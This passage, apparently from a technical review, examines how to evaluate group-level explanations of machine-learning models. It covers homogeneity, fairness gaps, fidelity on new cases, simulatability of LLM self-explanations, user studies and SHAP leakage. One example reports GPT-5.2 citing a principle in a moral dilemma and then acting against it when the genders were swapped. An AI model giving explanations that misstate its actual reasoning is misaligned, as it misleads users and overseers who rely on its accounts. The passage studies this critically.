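Small groups also have low losses by chance, because each member pulls the average towards itself. The four applicants can form two pairs in three ways. One has a loss of 0 and the other two each have a loss of 16, so random pairing gives a perfect result one time in three and an average loss of 10.7, compared with 16 for a single group. In general, randomly dividing *N* cases into *k* groups leaves an average of (*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1) of the loss for a single group. This is 82 per cent with 40 cases in eight groups, and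 99 per cent with 400 cases in four groups.

An evaluator can compare a method's loss with that of many random groupings with the same group sizes. This is a weak test because a method that searches through thousands of groupings will find one with a lower loss than a random grouping even when there is no pattern. A stricter test is to shuffle the attributions among the cases and run the whole search again.

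Herbinger and colleagues propose a related test, PINT, to determine whether a feature's curves vary enough to justify splitting at all. It shuffles the outcomes in the training data, trains a new model on the shuffled data and measures how much the curves differ. Repeating this many times shows how much the curves differ because of noise and correlated features alone. The test requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model repeatedly, which an outside auditor may not have.

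### Attributions recomputed inside the group

CohEx recomputes the attributions for new groups using only each group's own members as background data, which changes the numbers that the loss compares. In the earlier example, the model multiplies feature A by 4 when feature B is positive and doesn't use A otherwise. Suppose each of the two groups, B positive and B negative, has one member with A three units above average and one with A three units below.

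| Group | A's attributions, background of all cases | Loss | A's attributions, background of the group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B negative | +3, −3 | 9 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B positive | +9, −9 | 81 | +12, −12 | 144 |

Both halves of the table use the same model and groups. Recomputing the attributions removes the loss in the first group but raises it by more than three quarters in the second. The new attributions describe the model's behaviour within each group more accurately, but they don't consistently raise or lower the loss.

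Meng and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they compare CohEx with VINE. VINE should have an advantage on this measure because it does not have to keep its groups in separate regions. They say CohEx still wins because the two methods "use different local importance scores". Results from the version of CohEx's clustering that computes attributions only once support this explanation. On the patient data with LIME, the loss was 0.0011 for VINE, 0.0018 for this version and 0.0006 for full CohEx. On the images of handwritten digits, the losses were 1.55, 1.94 and 1.31 respectively. On these two tasks, CohEx beat VINE only when it recomputed the attributions and regrouped the cases to fit them.

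A fairer comparison would score each method's groups against one fixed set of reference attributions, computed with the same explainer and background data for every case. If CohEx's groups still have the lowest loss, they are better groups by this standard. If not, the advantage came from the new attributions, which would have to be justified by other tests.

Fixed attributions also have a drawback. In the group where B is negative, they would remain at +3 and −3 and suggest disagreement about a feature that the model does not use there. Herbinger and colleagues similarly conclude that keeping the original SHAP values in GADGET is faster but makes interactions among many features harder to detect. It is best to report both losses, the fixed one to compare methods and the recomputed one to describe the variation that remains within a group.

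### Members whom the average hides

Suppose a group has 20 applicants, 18 with an income attribution of +4 and two with −4. The group's explanation is +3.2. The squared distance is 0.64 for each of the 18 and 51.84 for each of the other two, so the loss is 5.76. If the total variance across all groups is large, that loss could look like a good fit, even though the explanation has the wrong sign for two applicants.

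The simplest safeguard is to report the average distance for the worst-served tenth of members along with the overall loss. Here that tenth is the two applicants, whose average distance is 51.84, nine times the loss for the whole group. A tenth is arbitrary, and in very small groups it makes more sense to list the largest distances.

It also matters which people the explanation fits badly. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of how much explanation quality differs between named subpopulations, such as men and women. The maximum gap from average is the difference between the overall quality and the quality for the worst-served subpopulation. The mean gap is the average difference in quality across all pairs of subpopulations. The paper applies these measures to fidelity, but both work equally well for homogeneity. If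 the 20 applicants are ten men and ten women, and both applicants with −4 are women, the loss is 10.88 for the women and 0.64 for the men. The maximum gap from average is then 10.88 − 5.76 = 5.12, and the mean gap, with only one pair to compare, is 10.88 − 0.64 = 10.24.

### Evidence on unequal quality

Research on demographic differences has mostly examined explanations of single predictions or whole models. It is still relevant to group-level explanations, because these usually build on the same base explainers and may cover both men and women, or several ethnic groups, at once.

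Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often LIME's simple models gave the same yes-or-no answer as the model they explained. For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For a network that predicted high incomes, agreement for the worse-served sex was 20.6 points below that for the other sex but only 6.9 points below the average, which implies that the worse-served sex made up about two thirds of the data. This fits their finding that the group with the poorest explanations is not always the minority, so checking only minorities is not enough.

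The gaps were much smaller in other settings. For logistic regression, a simpler model that LIME can approximate more easily, the worst-served group was at most 2 points below the average. SHAP had no gap when it used all features, because its attributions always add up to the model's prediction. It did have gaps when it used only some of them, and for both LIME and SHAP the gaps grew as the number of features fell. Shortening a group's explanation to its top few features may therefore harm some members more than others, so evaluators should measure the gap on the version that people will read.

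It is less clear how often such differences occur. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared two demographic groups in each of three datasets, using six explanation methods and several measures of quality. It found a statistically significant difference in 30 of 162 combinations (18.5 per cent), compared with about eight expected by chance alone. The share was 30.6 per cent for a fidelity measure that adds noise to the features an explanation treats as unimportant and records how much the prediction changes. Each test compared only five averages per group, one for each random split of the data, so it could easily have missed real differences.

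Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found far more differences. They tested six attribution methods on five language models, mostly using pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words. Explanation quality differed significantly between male and female sentences in 72.4 per cent of 5,040 combinations. In 54.8 per cent, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which they call considerable but statisticians usually call small. They compared scores for individual sentences instead of five averages, which makes small differences easier to detect. Two of their four datasets also asked the model to identify gender, so the gendered words had to affect the prediction. Differences were less common when gender mattered less to the task.

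Biased training data do not fully explain these results. When Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the models from scratch on balanced sentence pairs, more than 80 per cent of the runs still showed a significant difference. The results also depend on the explanation method, but the studies do not support a general ranking of methods. LIME showed a significant difference in only 11 per cent of the combinations that Dai and colleagues tested, but it was among the three methods that most often showed sizeable differences in the study by Dhaini and colleagues.

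Gaps in fidelity between demographic groups come partly from the data and the model. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) ran simulations and found that these gaps grew when the groups had different feature values, when the relationship between features and outcome differed between groups, and when the data lacked relevant features. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. When the relationship between features and outcome differs, one explanation has to cover two patterns. This is a form of aggregation bias, and the natural remedy is to split the group.

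A difference in quality can come from the model rather than the explanation. Dai and colleagues note that explanations for one population may be longer because the model uses more features for it, and that shortening them to match the others could make them less accurate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a more worrying case from healthcare, in which SHAP and LIME explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients.

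Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by training the explanations differently. Giving more weight to the cases that LIME's linear models got wrong helped on three of four datasets when the model being explained was a neural network, but gaps of 1 to 2 points sometimes remained. Balancing the number of cases from each population when fitting a decision tree did not help consistently. A group-level method can also put the members that the explanation fits poorly in a group of their own, if a short description can distinguish them from the others. Otherwise, the evaluator can still report the size of the gap and the population it affects, so that readers know for whom the explanation is least reliable.

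## Testing whether the explanation predicts the model on new cases

An explanation can match the attributions of every member of its group and still not help predict the model's output for a new applicant. Fidelity measures how well an explanation predicts the model by comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs.

A fidelity test on unseen cases has four steps:

1. Divide the data into three parts: one for finding the groups and their explanations, one for choosing settings such as the number of groups, and one for the final score.
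2. Assign each case in the last part to a group, using only its features.
3. Use that group's explanation to predict the model's output.
4. Run the model on the case and compare.

Step 3 requires an explanation that yields a prediction, such as a rule, a curve or a formula. The statement "Income matters most for applicants under 30" doesn't yield one. A group's average SHAP attributions yield only the same prediction for every member, because adding them to the overall average prediction gives the group's average.

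Suppose a bank's model scores each applicant. The explanation is "10 plus income" for applicants under 30 and "90 minus debt" for those 30 or older, with income and debt in thousands.

| New applicant | Explanation's prediction | Model's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, income 40, debt 5 | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| Age 28, income 60, debt 30 | 70 | 54 | +16 |
| Age 45, income 50, debt 20 | 70 | 73 | −3 |
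| Age 60, income 30, debt 45 | 45 | 39 | +6 |

The root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is √(305/4) = 8.7 points. Most of the error comes from the 28-year-old, because the rule for young applicants ignores this applicant's large debt. If the bank approves scores of 55 or more, the explanation and the model agree on three of the four decisions.

Both figures should be compared with a baseline. Guessing the model's average score of 54.5 for everyone would give an error of 12.1, so the two rules help to predict scores. But rejecting everyone would also match the model on three of the four decisions, so in this small sample the rules predict approvals no better than a constant guess.

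### How the answer can leak into the test

The test is worthless if the evaluator looks at the model's output before choosing a group for each case. For example, an evaluator could write two explanations, "the model approves" and "the model rejects", and assign each applicant to the one that fits best. Agreement would be 100 per cent for any yes-or-no model, but nobody could use these explanations to predict a decision. Gao and colleagues point out that the obvious way of learning groups, which assigns each training case to the explanation that fits it best, has this flaw, because the user would need to know the model's output for a new case before assigning it to a group in the same way.

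Scoring the groups on the data that formed them causes a different leak. If each group contains two applicants with different incomes, a straight line relating income to the score can pass exactly through both points, so the error will be zero in every group, whatever the model does. Larger groups reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the method has still chosen the boundaries to suit those cases. Choosing the number of groups that gives the best result on the final test data also leaks information, which is why step 1 sets aside a separate part of the data for such choices.

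### GIME's objective

GIME, the method of Gao and colleagues, was an early attempt to optimise and test fidelity on unseen cases together with the group definitions. Where LIME uses altered copies of one case, GIME fits *K* linear models to altered copies of all the training cases. It minimises

Σₖ Σᵢ *p*(*k* | *x*ᵢ) · Σ_{*x′* near *x*ᵢ} *ω*(*x*ᵢ, *x′*) · (*f*(*x′*) − *θ*ₖ·*x′*)² + penalties.

Here *f* is the black box, *θ*ₖ is group *k*'s explanation, a list of coefficients, and *x′* is an altered copy of case *x*ᵢ. The weight *ω* is larger for copies closer to the original. The term *p*(*k* | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that case *x*ᵢ belongs to group *k*, so an explanation's errors count most for the cases most likely to belong to its group. The penalties keep the explanations and the group definitions simple.

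The membership probability depends only on the features, which prevents the first kind of leak. Each group has a direction *φ*ₖ, and *p*(*k* | *x*) is proportional to exp(*τ φ*ₖ·*x*/‖*x*‖), where *τ* sets how sharp the boundaries are. Suppose *τ* = 5, two groups have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a case has feature values (3, 4). Dividing these values by the vector's length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), so the exponents are 3 and 4 and the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. A case with values (30, 40) has the same direction and gets the same probabilities, so GIME cannot separate mild from extreme versions of the same profile, which could matter if the model treats them differently.

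The search starts with groups from k-means and fits an explanation to each. It then alternates between adjusting the regions and refitting the explanations, holding one fixed while it changes the other.

### GIME's results

Gao and colleagues compared GIME with five other methods on three text datasets and three tabular datasets. LIME and MAPLE, another local method, each supplied a few representative explanations. MAME, the multilevel method that merges LIME explanations into a tree, supplied some from its groups. The other two were simple group methods. Cluster-then-explain groups similar cases and fits a linear model to each group, while explain-then-cluster groups similar local explanations and averages them. All methods used linear explanations with the same number of features. The table gives the RMSE on unseen cases for the tabular datasets.

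| Method | Car fuel consumption | Wine quality | Crime in communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIME | 0.127 | 0.236 | 0.240 |
| Cluster-then-explain | 0.157 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| MAPLE | 0.175 | 0.371 | 0.282 |
| MAME | 0.212 | 0.356 | 0.493 |
| Explain-then-cluster | 0.368 | 0.346 | 0.515 |
| LIME | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.532 |

GIME had the lowest error on all three, 15 to 19 per cent below the next best method. On the texts, its explanations gave the same label as the model for 77 to 81 per cent of test inputs, one to four percentage points more than the next best method. None of the five alternatives always guessed the same answer, so it is hard to judge how good these levels of agreement are.

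Good homogeneity does not guarantee good predictions. Explain-then-cluster forms groups with similar attributions, the property that homogeneity measures, yet its error on the car data was more than twice that of cluster-then-explain. Grouping by attributions does not always predict badly, though, since explain-then-cluster came second on two of the three text datasets.

Part of GIME's lead comes from how the test assigns new cases. Most other methods have no rule for this, so Gao and colleagues tried three rules for each and kept the one that worked best on the validation data. This is reasonable, but a poor result may reflect a bad assignment rather than a bad explanation. They also scored each method on ten altered copies of every test case, not on the case itself. The copies show whether the explanation describes the model's behaviour around the case, but some may be unrealistic, such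 as a very light car with a huge engine. A user who only wants to predict decisions about real applicants should test the methods on those applicants instead.

### More groups, fewer cases

Adding groups tends to improve homogeneity but can reduce fidelity on unseen cases. On a set of newsgroup articles about Christianity and atheism, GIME's fidelity rose until there were about 15 groups and then slowly declined. When there are too few groups, each explanation has to cover different kinds of behaviour, and when there are too many, each rests on little data and a new case is more likely to end up in the wrong group. The peak is a natural upper limit on the number of groups, although a reader may well accept slightly lower fidelity to get five groups instead of 15.

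Fidelity also depends on which cases the explanations claim to cover. Suppose method A covers 40 of 100 new applicants and predicts the model's decision correctly for 38 of them, or 95 per cent, while method B covers all 100 and predicts 87 correctly. If 39 of B's 40 most confident predictions are correct, B has higher fidelity than A at the same coverage, and it also predicts 48 of the other 60 decisions correctly.

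Gao and colleagues made this comparison by counting a case as covered only if its highest membership probability exceeded a threshold, which they varied to cover between 20 and 100 per cent of the cases. GIME had the best fidelity at every level, and its fidelity rose steadily as coverage fell. For some other methods, including MAPLE, keeping only the most confident assignments did not always improve fidelity, so users could not rely on a high membership probability to tell them that the explanation applies.

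### Do similar cases get the same label?

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, measure something simpler that does not require a formula for the model's output. Their explanation is a small set of features, *K*, which divides all inputs into regions whose members have the same values for those features. Its global relevance is

relevance(*K*) = P[*f*(*x*) = *f*(*z*)],

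where *x* is a random case and *z* is another random case with the same values for the features in *K*. If a share *p* of a region's cases gets one of two labels, two random cases from it agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

In the patient example, the model predicts disease for everyone over 32 and for younger patients with a family fraction above 0.7. Suppose half of all patients are over 32 and, independently of age, 30 per cent have a family fraction above 0.7. If *K* contains only "over 32", two older patients always get the same prediction, and two younger patients get the same prediction with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The relevance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.79.

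| Features in *K* | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.545 |
| Family fraction above 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Over 32 | 0.79 |
| Both | 1 |

Relevance compares two random cases, either of which may be the exception, so it can be lower than the share of predictions a user would get right. For example, someone who knows only whether patients are over 32, and guesses the more common label in each region, would be right for 85 per cent of patients, but the relevance is lower. Relevance also needs a baseline, because for a model that approves 90 per cent of applicants, an empty set of features already has a relevance of 0.82.

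The measure omits information that a group-level explanation should provide. A set of features does not specify what the model predicts in each region, so "age" has a relevance of 0.79 whether the model favours the old or the young. The average also hides differences between regions. Predictions for older patients always agree, while those for younger patients agree only slightly more than half the time. The formula works just as well on individual groups, including those drawn by another method, so an evaluator can report relevance for each group.

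Koriche and Bounia also assume that features have a limited number of values and are independent, which real features rarely are. For a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, their method chose three yes-or-no tests: over 31, under 25, and more than two prior offences. The chance that two cases in the same region got different labels was 13.8 per cent. But two of the eight regions require people to be both over 31 and under 25. Nobody can belong to these regions, but they still contribute to the result because the method assumes the features are independent.

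Finding the best features is a separate problem. A greedy search adds one feature at a time and can miss features that are useful only together. For example, if a model checks whether two yes-or-no features match, and each is equally likely to be yes or no, either feature alone has a relevance of 0.5, the same as using no features, while both together have a relevance of 1. Koriche and Bounia's method detects such combinations. Across nine real datasets, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy search. But the greedy sets were never more than 0.018 worse than the best and took less than a second to find. On the five datasets with times in the main results, Koriche and Bounia's method took up to 41 minutes in the largest runs.

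### Explanations in words

When a language model explains an answer in words, the explanation often covers a group of inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect the same answer for every other bird. Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the model's output for a changed input. Only counterfactual simulation tests whether the explanation holds beyond the original case.

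Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, defined two measures for counterfactual simulation:

precision = (related inputs for which the predicted answer is correct) / (related inputs for which the explanation implies an answer)

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those inputs

For the eagle explanation, suppose the related questions are whether penguins, sparrows, robins, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question is excluded. A reader expects the model to answer "yes" to the other four. If the model answers "no" for penguins and ostriches, precision is 2/4 = 0.5, even though the model's answers are right and the explanation is wrong. One possible measure of similarity is the Jaccard index of the questions' content words. "Penguins fly" and "sparrows fly" share one of three distinct words, as does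 every other pair, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

Precision is fidelity on the covered cases, and coverage is the share of all inputs that those cases make up. Generality measures how varied the covered cases are, so it does not replace coverage.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 per cent on yes-or-no questions that required several reasoning steps. They also asked people how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), so an explanation can be true and well argued but still poorly predict what the model will answer next.

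Open-ended outputs, such as summaries, need a different definition of a correct prediction because many answers could be consistent with the explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as correct if the model's output falls within the set of outputs the reader considers possible. A wider set makes a correct prediction easier, so vague explanations have an advantage unless the evaluator also reports how much the explanation narrows the possibilities.

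### How much the explanation adds

A precision of 80 per cent is not impressive if people could predict 80 per cent of the answers without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have other language models predict each answer twice, without the explanation and with it. Their measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

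If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30 per cent of the errors.

The choice of related inputs can determine the result. If they are too close to the original, the predictor can repeat the first answer, and if they are too far from it, the predictor needs facts the explanation does not mention. Mayne and colleagues took real records from tables about patients, employees and others, and paired those that differed in at most two features. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs, the models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent. These explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

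These averages include some very bad explanations. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

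*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests causal claims more directly by editing the prompt. In one example, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. One explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. With neutral names, the error occurred in only one of 30 answers, so the explanation correctly predicted the effect of the change.

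Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to evaluate three tools that describe a language model's internal activity. A second model had to predict whether an edit would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools helped the second model predict more accurately than it did from the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier tests where researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but almost never how the two were connected. One tool produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. A group-level explanation that only lists important features has the same weakness, because it does not predict an outcome.

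### Predictors that ignore the explanation

A language model can replace a human predictor at much lower cost, but it may solve the task itself instead of using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers people's occupations from their biographies. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, predictors that saw only a description of the task and the class names scored above 70 per cent, and adding explanations raised the scores little. To score that high without any information about the classifier, the predictors must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of its errors, presumably because the same texts are hard for both to classify.

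Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" was supposed to force the predictors to use the explanations. But Poché and colleagues showed that a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, for example "surgeon", beat all the real explanations. It did so because it revealed what the hidden labels stood for, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier works.

They recommend including such a dummy explanation as a baseline, using several predictors and testing on many cases that the model gets wrong. Testing on the model's errors matters for group-level explanations of any kind, because when the model is right, a person who knows the subject can predict its output without understanding the model. Their predictors were fairly small models that did not reason step by step. Larger predictors might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better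 at solving the task.

The term "utility" can also cause confusion. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) measure the "predictive utility" of natural-language explanations by whether a language model solves tasks better with them in its prompt. An explanation may improve the model's performance a great deal without helping anyone predict its mistakes. They also found that different measures of the faithfulness of natural-language explanations can disagree substantially, so a high score on one of them cannot replace a prediction test.

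### Tests with people

Results from language models do not reliably apply to people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked both to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of 28 people from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. They raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, averaged across explanations from GPT-4 and two other models. On the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time.

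The human gain also depended on how the researchers had built the questions. It was 6 points when they added relevant facts to the original question, and between −2 and +1 when language models wrote the new questions. Each of these figures comes from 100 questions. The overall gain was 2 points, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. If we treat the two rounds as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the overall gain could easily be due to chance.

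Gao and colleagues tested GIME's explanations on people in two stages, which suits group-level explanations. Five native English speakers studied each method's explanations and descriptions of where they applied. They then received five new cases, matched each one to an explanation and predicted the model's output. The possible outputs were positive or negative for film reviews and one of four ranges for cars.

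| Method | Reviews: matched correctly | Reviews: predicted correctly | Cars: matched correctly | Cars: predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIME | 92% | 84% | 96% | 92% |
| MAPLE | 72% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| Cluster-then-explain | 68% | 64% | 84% | 76% |
| Explain-then-cluster | 76% | 68% | – | – |
| MAME | – | – | 80% | 76% |

Measuring matching and prediction separately helps to locate a failure. If people match cases correctly but predict badly, the problem is in the explanation, whereas frequent mismatches suggest a problem in the group description. With MAPLE, people predicted more reviews correctly than they matched, so at least one correct prediction did not come from the right explanation. People can guess whether a film review is positive without an explanation, and the study had no condition without explanations to measure how often such guesses would be correct.

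Each percentage represents only 25 answers. GIME's lead over MAPLE in predicting reviews is 21 correct answers to 19. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GIME's 84 per cent would run from about 65 to 94 per cent. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. A study this small can show that people misunderstand a group description, but it cannot rank methods that differ by two or three answers.

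### The study of group counterfactuals

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger study, with 207 participants. The model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the training phase, participants guessed the model's predictions for 40 people, seeing its answer and a counterfactual explanation after each guess. In the test phase, they guessed its predictions for 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

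The 40 people described in the training phase formed eight sets of five similar people. In the first condition, 68 participants saw a different counterfactual for each person, such as "if Joe had worked 45 hours a week and had a doctorate, he would have earned over $50,000". In the second, 70 participants saw counterfactuals that gave all five members of a set the same target values, such as 50 hours and a bachelor's degree. In the third, 69 participants saw these same group counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

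| Measure (average) | Individual counterfactuals | Group counterfactuals | Group counterfactuals with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the test phase | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction, sum of eight ratings | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust, sum of eight ratings | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

Warren and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion that group counterfactuals bring "modest but definite improvements" in understanding. The standard test for differences between the three conditions found no significant difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.84), confidence (*p* = 0.24) or trust (*p* = 0.23). For satisfaction, the paper prints the same test result as for confidence, apparently by mistake. Recalculating it from the published averages and standard deviations gives *p* ≈ 0.06.

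The positive conclusion comes from a different test, for an increase from individual counterfactuals to group counterfactuals to group counterfactuals with a hint. The result was significant for all four measures, even though average accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it. The test also appears to have compared the conditions across the 40 test items, or across the eight questions of each questionnaire, rather than across participants. If so, it shows that the pattern was consistent between items, but not that it would recur with other people.

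Accuracy rose from 79.5 per cent in training to 82.9 per cent in the test phase, with all conditions combined. But every participant had seen the correct answer after each training guess, and the two phases used records of different people. Without a group that received feedback but no explanations, nobody can tell whether the counterfactuals helped. The model had also classified all the chosen cases correctly, so participants could predict its answers just by knowing who tends to earn more. This may be why accuracy was already about 80 per cent at the start, which left little room for improvement.

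With 207 participants, the study had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which for a comparison of two conditions conventionally means half a standard deviation. Here that is about 5 percentage points of accuracy, or two of the 40 test cases. The observed advantage of group over individual counterfactuals was 2.3 points, about one case. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to +5.5 points, so the results are compatible with a useful benefit or with none. Detecting a true difference of 2.3 points with 80 per cent probability would take about 270 people in each condition. Using harder cases, on which the model is sometimes wrong, would probably give a clear answer more cheaply than recruiting so many more participants.

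### Why satisfaction is not enough

Satisfaction and accuracy can move in different directions. In Warren and colleagues' study, people who saw group counterfactuals without the hint had the highest average accuracy and the lowest satisfaction. Adding the hint raised average satisfaction by 2.7 points, although the counterfactuals were identical and equally faithful to the model. These differences are uncertain, but other studies show a similar pattern. With explanations, the confidence of Hong and Roth's participants rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy hardly changed.

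*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Users said they were satisfied with the placebic explanations, and satisfaction was only weakly related to their test scores. The test identified the useful explanations better than satisfaction ratings did. This may be partly because people judge an explanation by whether the change it suggests seems feasible and whether they trust the explanation. These were the best predictors of satisfaction in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), which surveyed about 200 people. A suggestion to work five more hours a week can seem feasible and trustworthy even if it would not change the model's decision.

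Most users cannot check an explanation against the model, so their ratings are weak evidence of its faithfulness. Ratings still matter because people may not read explanations they find confusing or irritating. To test whether an explanation's content helps people predict the model, a study can give some participants explanations swapped between groups, which have the same length and style but describe the wrong applicants. If these participants predict the model as well as those given the correct explanations, the correct content did not help, however satisfied the participants were.

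## Testing whether the explanation depends only on the group

If a bank changes how its model treats pensioners, the explanation for applicants under 30 should stay the same. Meng and colleagues define this property, locality, by comparing two models. If both give the same outputs inside a group, the group should get the same explanation from both, however much the models differ elsewhere.

Averaging the LIME or SHAP values of a group's members usually violates locality, because by default both methods alter cases using values from the whole dataset. For example, an altered copy of a 25-year-old's case may have an age of 70, and the model's output for that copy then affects the 25-year-old's attributions.

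### How an unused feature gets credit

Suppose a lender's model uses income, *X*₁, as the score for employees and savings, *X*₃, as the score for self-employed applicants, so an employee's savings never affect their score. A third feature, *Z*, is 0 for employees and 1 for the self-employed. Half of the applicants are self-employed, and the three features are independent. The lender records income and savings relative to their means, so both average zero.

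Until SHAP reveals *Z*, the applicant could belong to either group, so revealing income changes the expected score by *x*₁/2 and revealing savings changes it by *x*₃/2. Once SHAP has revealed that the applicant is an employee, income changes the score by the full *x*₁ and savings by nothing. Income and savings each come before *Z* in half of the possible orders, which gives these attributions for an employee:

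- income: ½ · *x*₁/2 + ½ · *x*₁ = ¾*x*₁
- savings: ½ · *x*₃/2 + ½ · 0 = ¼*x*₃
- employment status: the remainder, ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₃)

If the background data contain only employees, SHAP never uses *Z* = 1. It then attributes all of *x*₁ to income and nothing to the other two features. The table shows both versions for four employees, with the attributions in the order income, savings, status.

| Income, savings | Background of all applicants | Background of employees |
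|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 3, 2, −1 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 4, −8 | 3, −2, 3 | 4, 0, 0 |
| −4, 8 | −3, 2, −3 | −4, 0, 0 |
| −4, −8 | −3, −2, 1 | −4, 0, 0 |
| Average | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 0, 0 |

The signed averages hide the leak because the positive and negative values for savings cancel out. The leak is visible in the absolute values, where savings appear two thirds as important as income.

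Signed averages also hide the effect of income. In the right-hand column this is unavoidable, because signed Shapley values add up to zero over the data that serve as their own background. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) point this out in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* and use squared values instead. This matters for CohEx, whose published formula takes the plain average of the members' attributions. With exact SHAP values and the whole group as background, that average would be zero for every feature of every model. Meng and colleagues report nonzero explanations, so they presumably used absolute values or a different version of SHAP.

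### The theorem on piecewise linear models

Amoukou and Brunel prove that such leaks can occur in any piecewise linear model with box-shaped regions, which applies a different linear formula in each region. The proof assumes independent features and exact calculation, so correlation and sampling error do not cause these leaks. A feature's SHAP value is a sum with one term for each region, including those the case does not belong to. The value can therefore be nonzero even if the feature's coefficient is zero in the case's own region and no boundary depends on the feature.

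With two regions and a single switching feature, such as employment status, the credit for an unused feature works out at

leak = ½ · P(other region) · *a* · (*x* − E[*X*]),

where *a* is the feature's coefficient in the other region. For the lender this is ½ · ½ · *x*₃, as before. If employees made up only 10 per cent of applicants, savings would get 0.45*x*₃ and income only 0.55*x*₁. SHAP values are thus least local for small groups, which a global explanation is also most likely to miss.

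The formula also shows how precisely a method has to find the boundary. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same model as the lender's, but with a continuous switching feature that ranges from −1 to 1 and changes the rule at 0. Its method, FD-Trees, split the data at 0.02, so about 2 per cent of the lower group's background was on the wrong side. This reduces the leak from 25 per cent of the unused feature's value to about 1 per cent. Many models have no sharp boundary. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) define regional explanations by restricting all background data to the region, and acknowledge that this may take many regions when effects change smoothly.

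Amoukou and Brunel see consequences for neural networks, many of which are piecewise linear. But the regions of these networks generally have sloping boundaries, so the theorem applies more directly to decision trees with a linear formula in each leaf.

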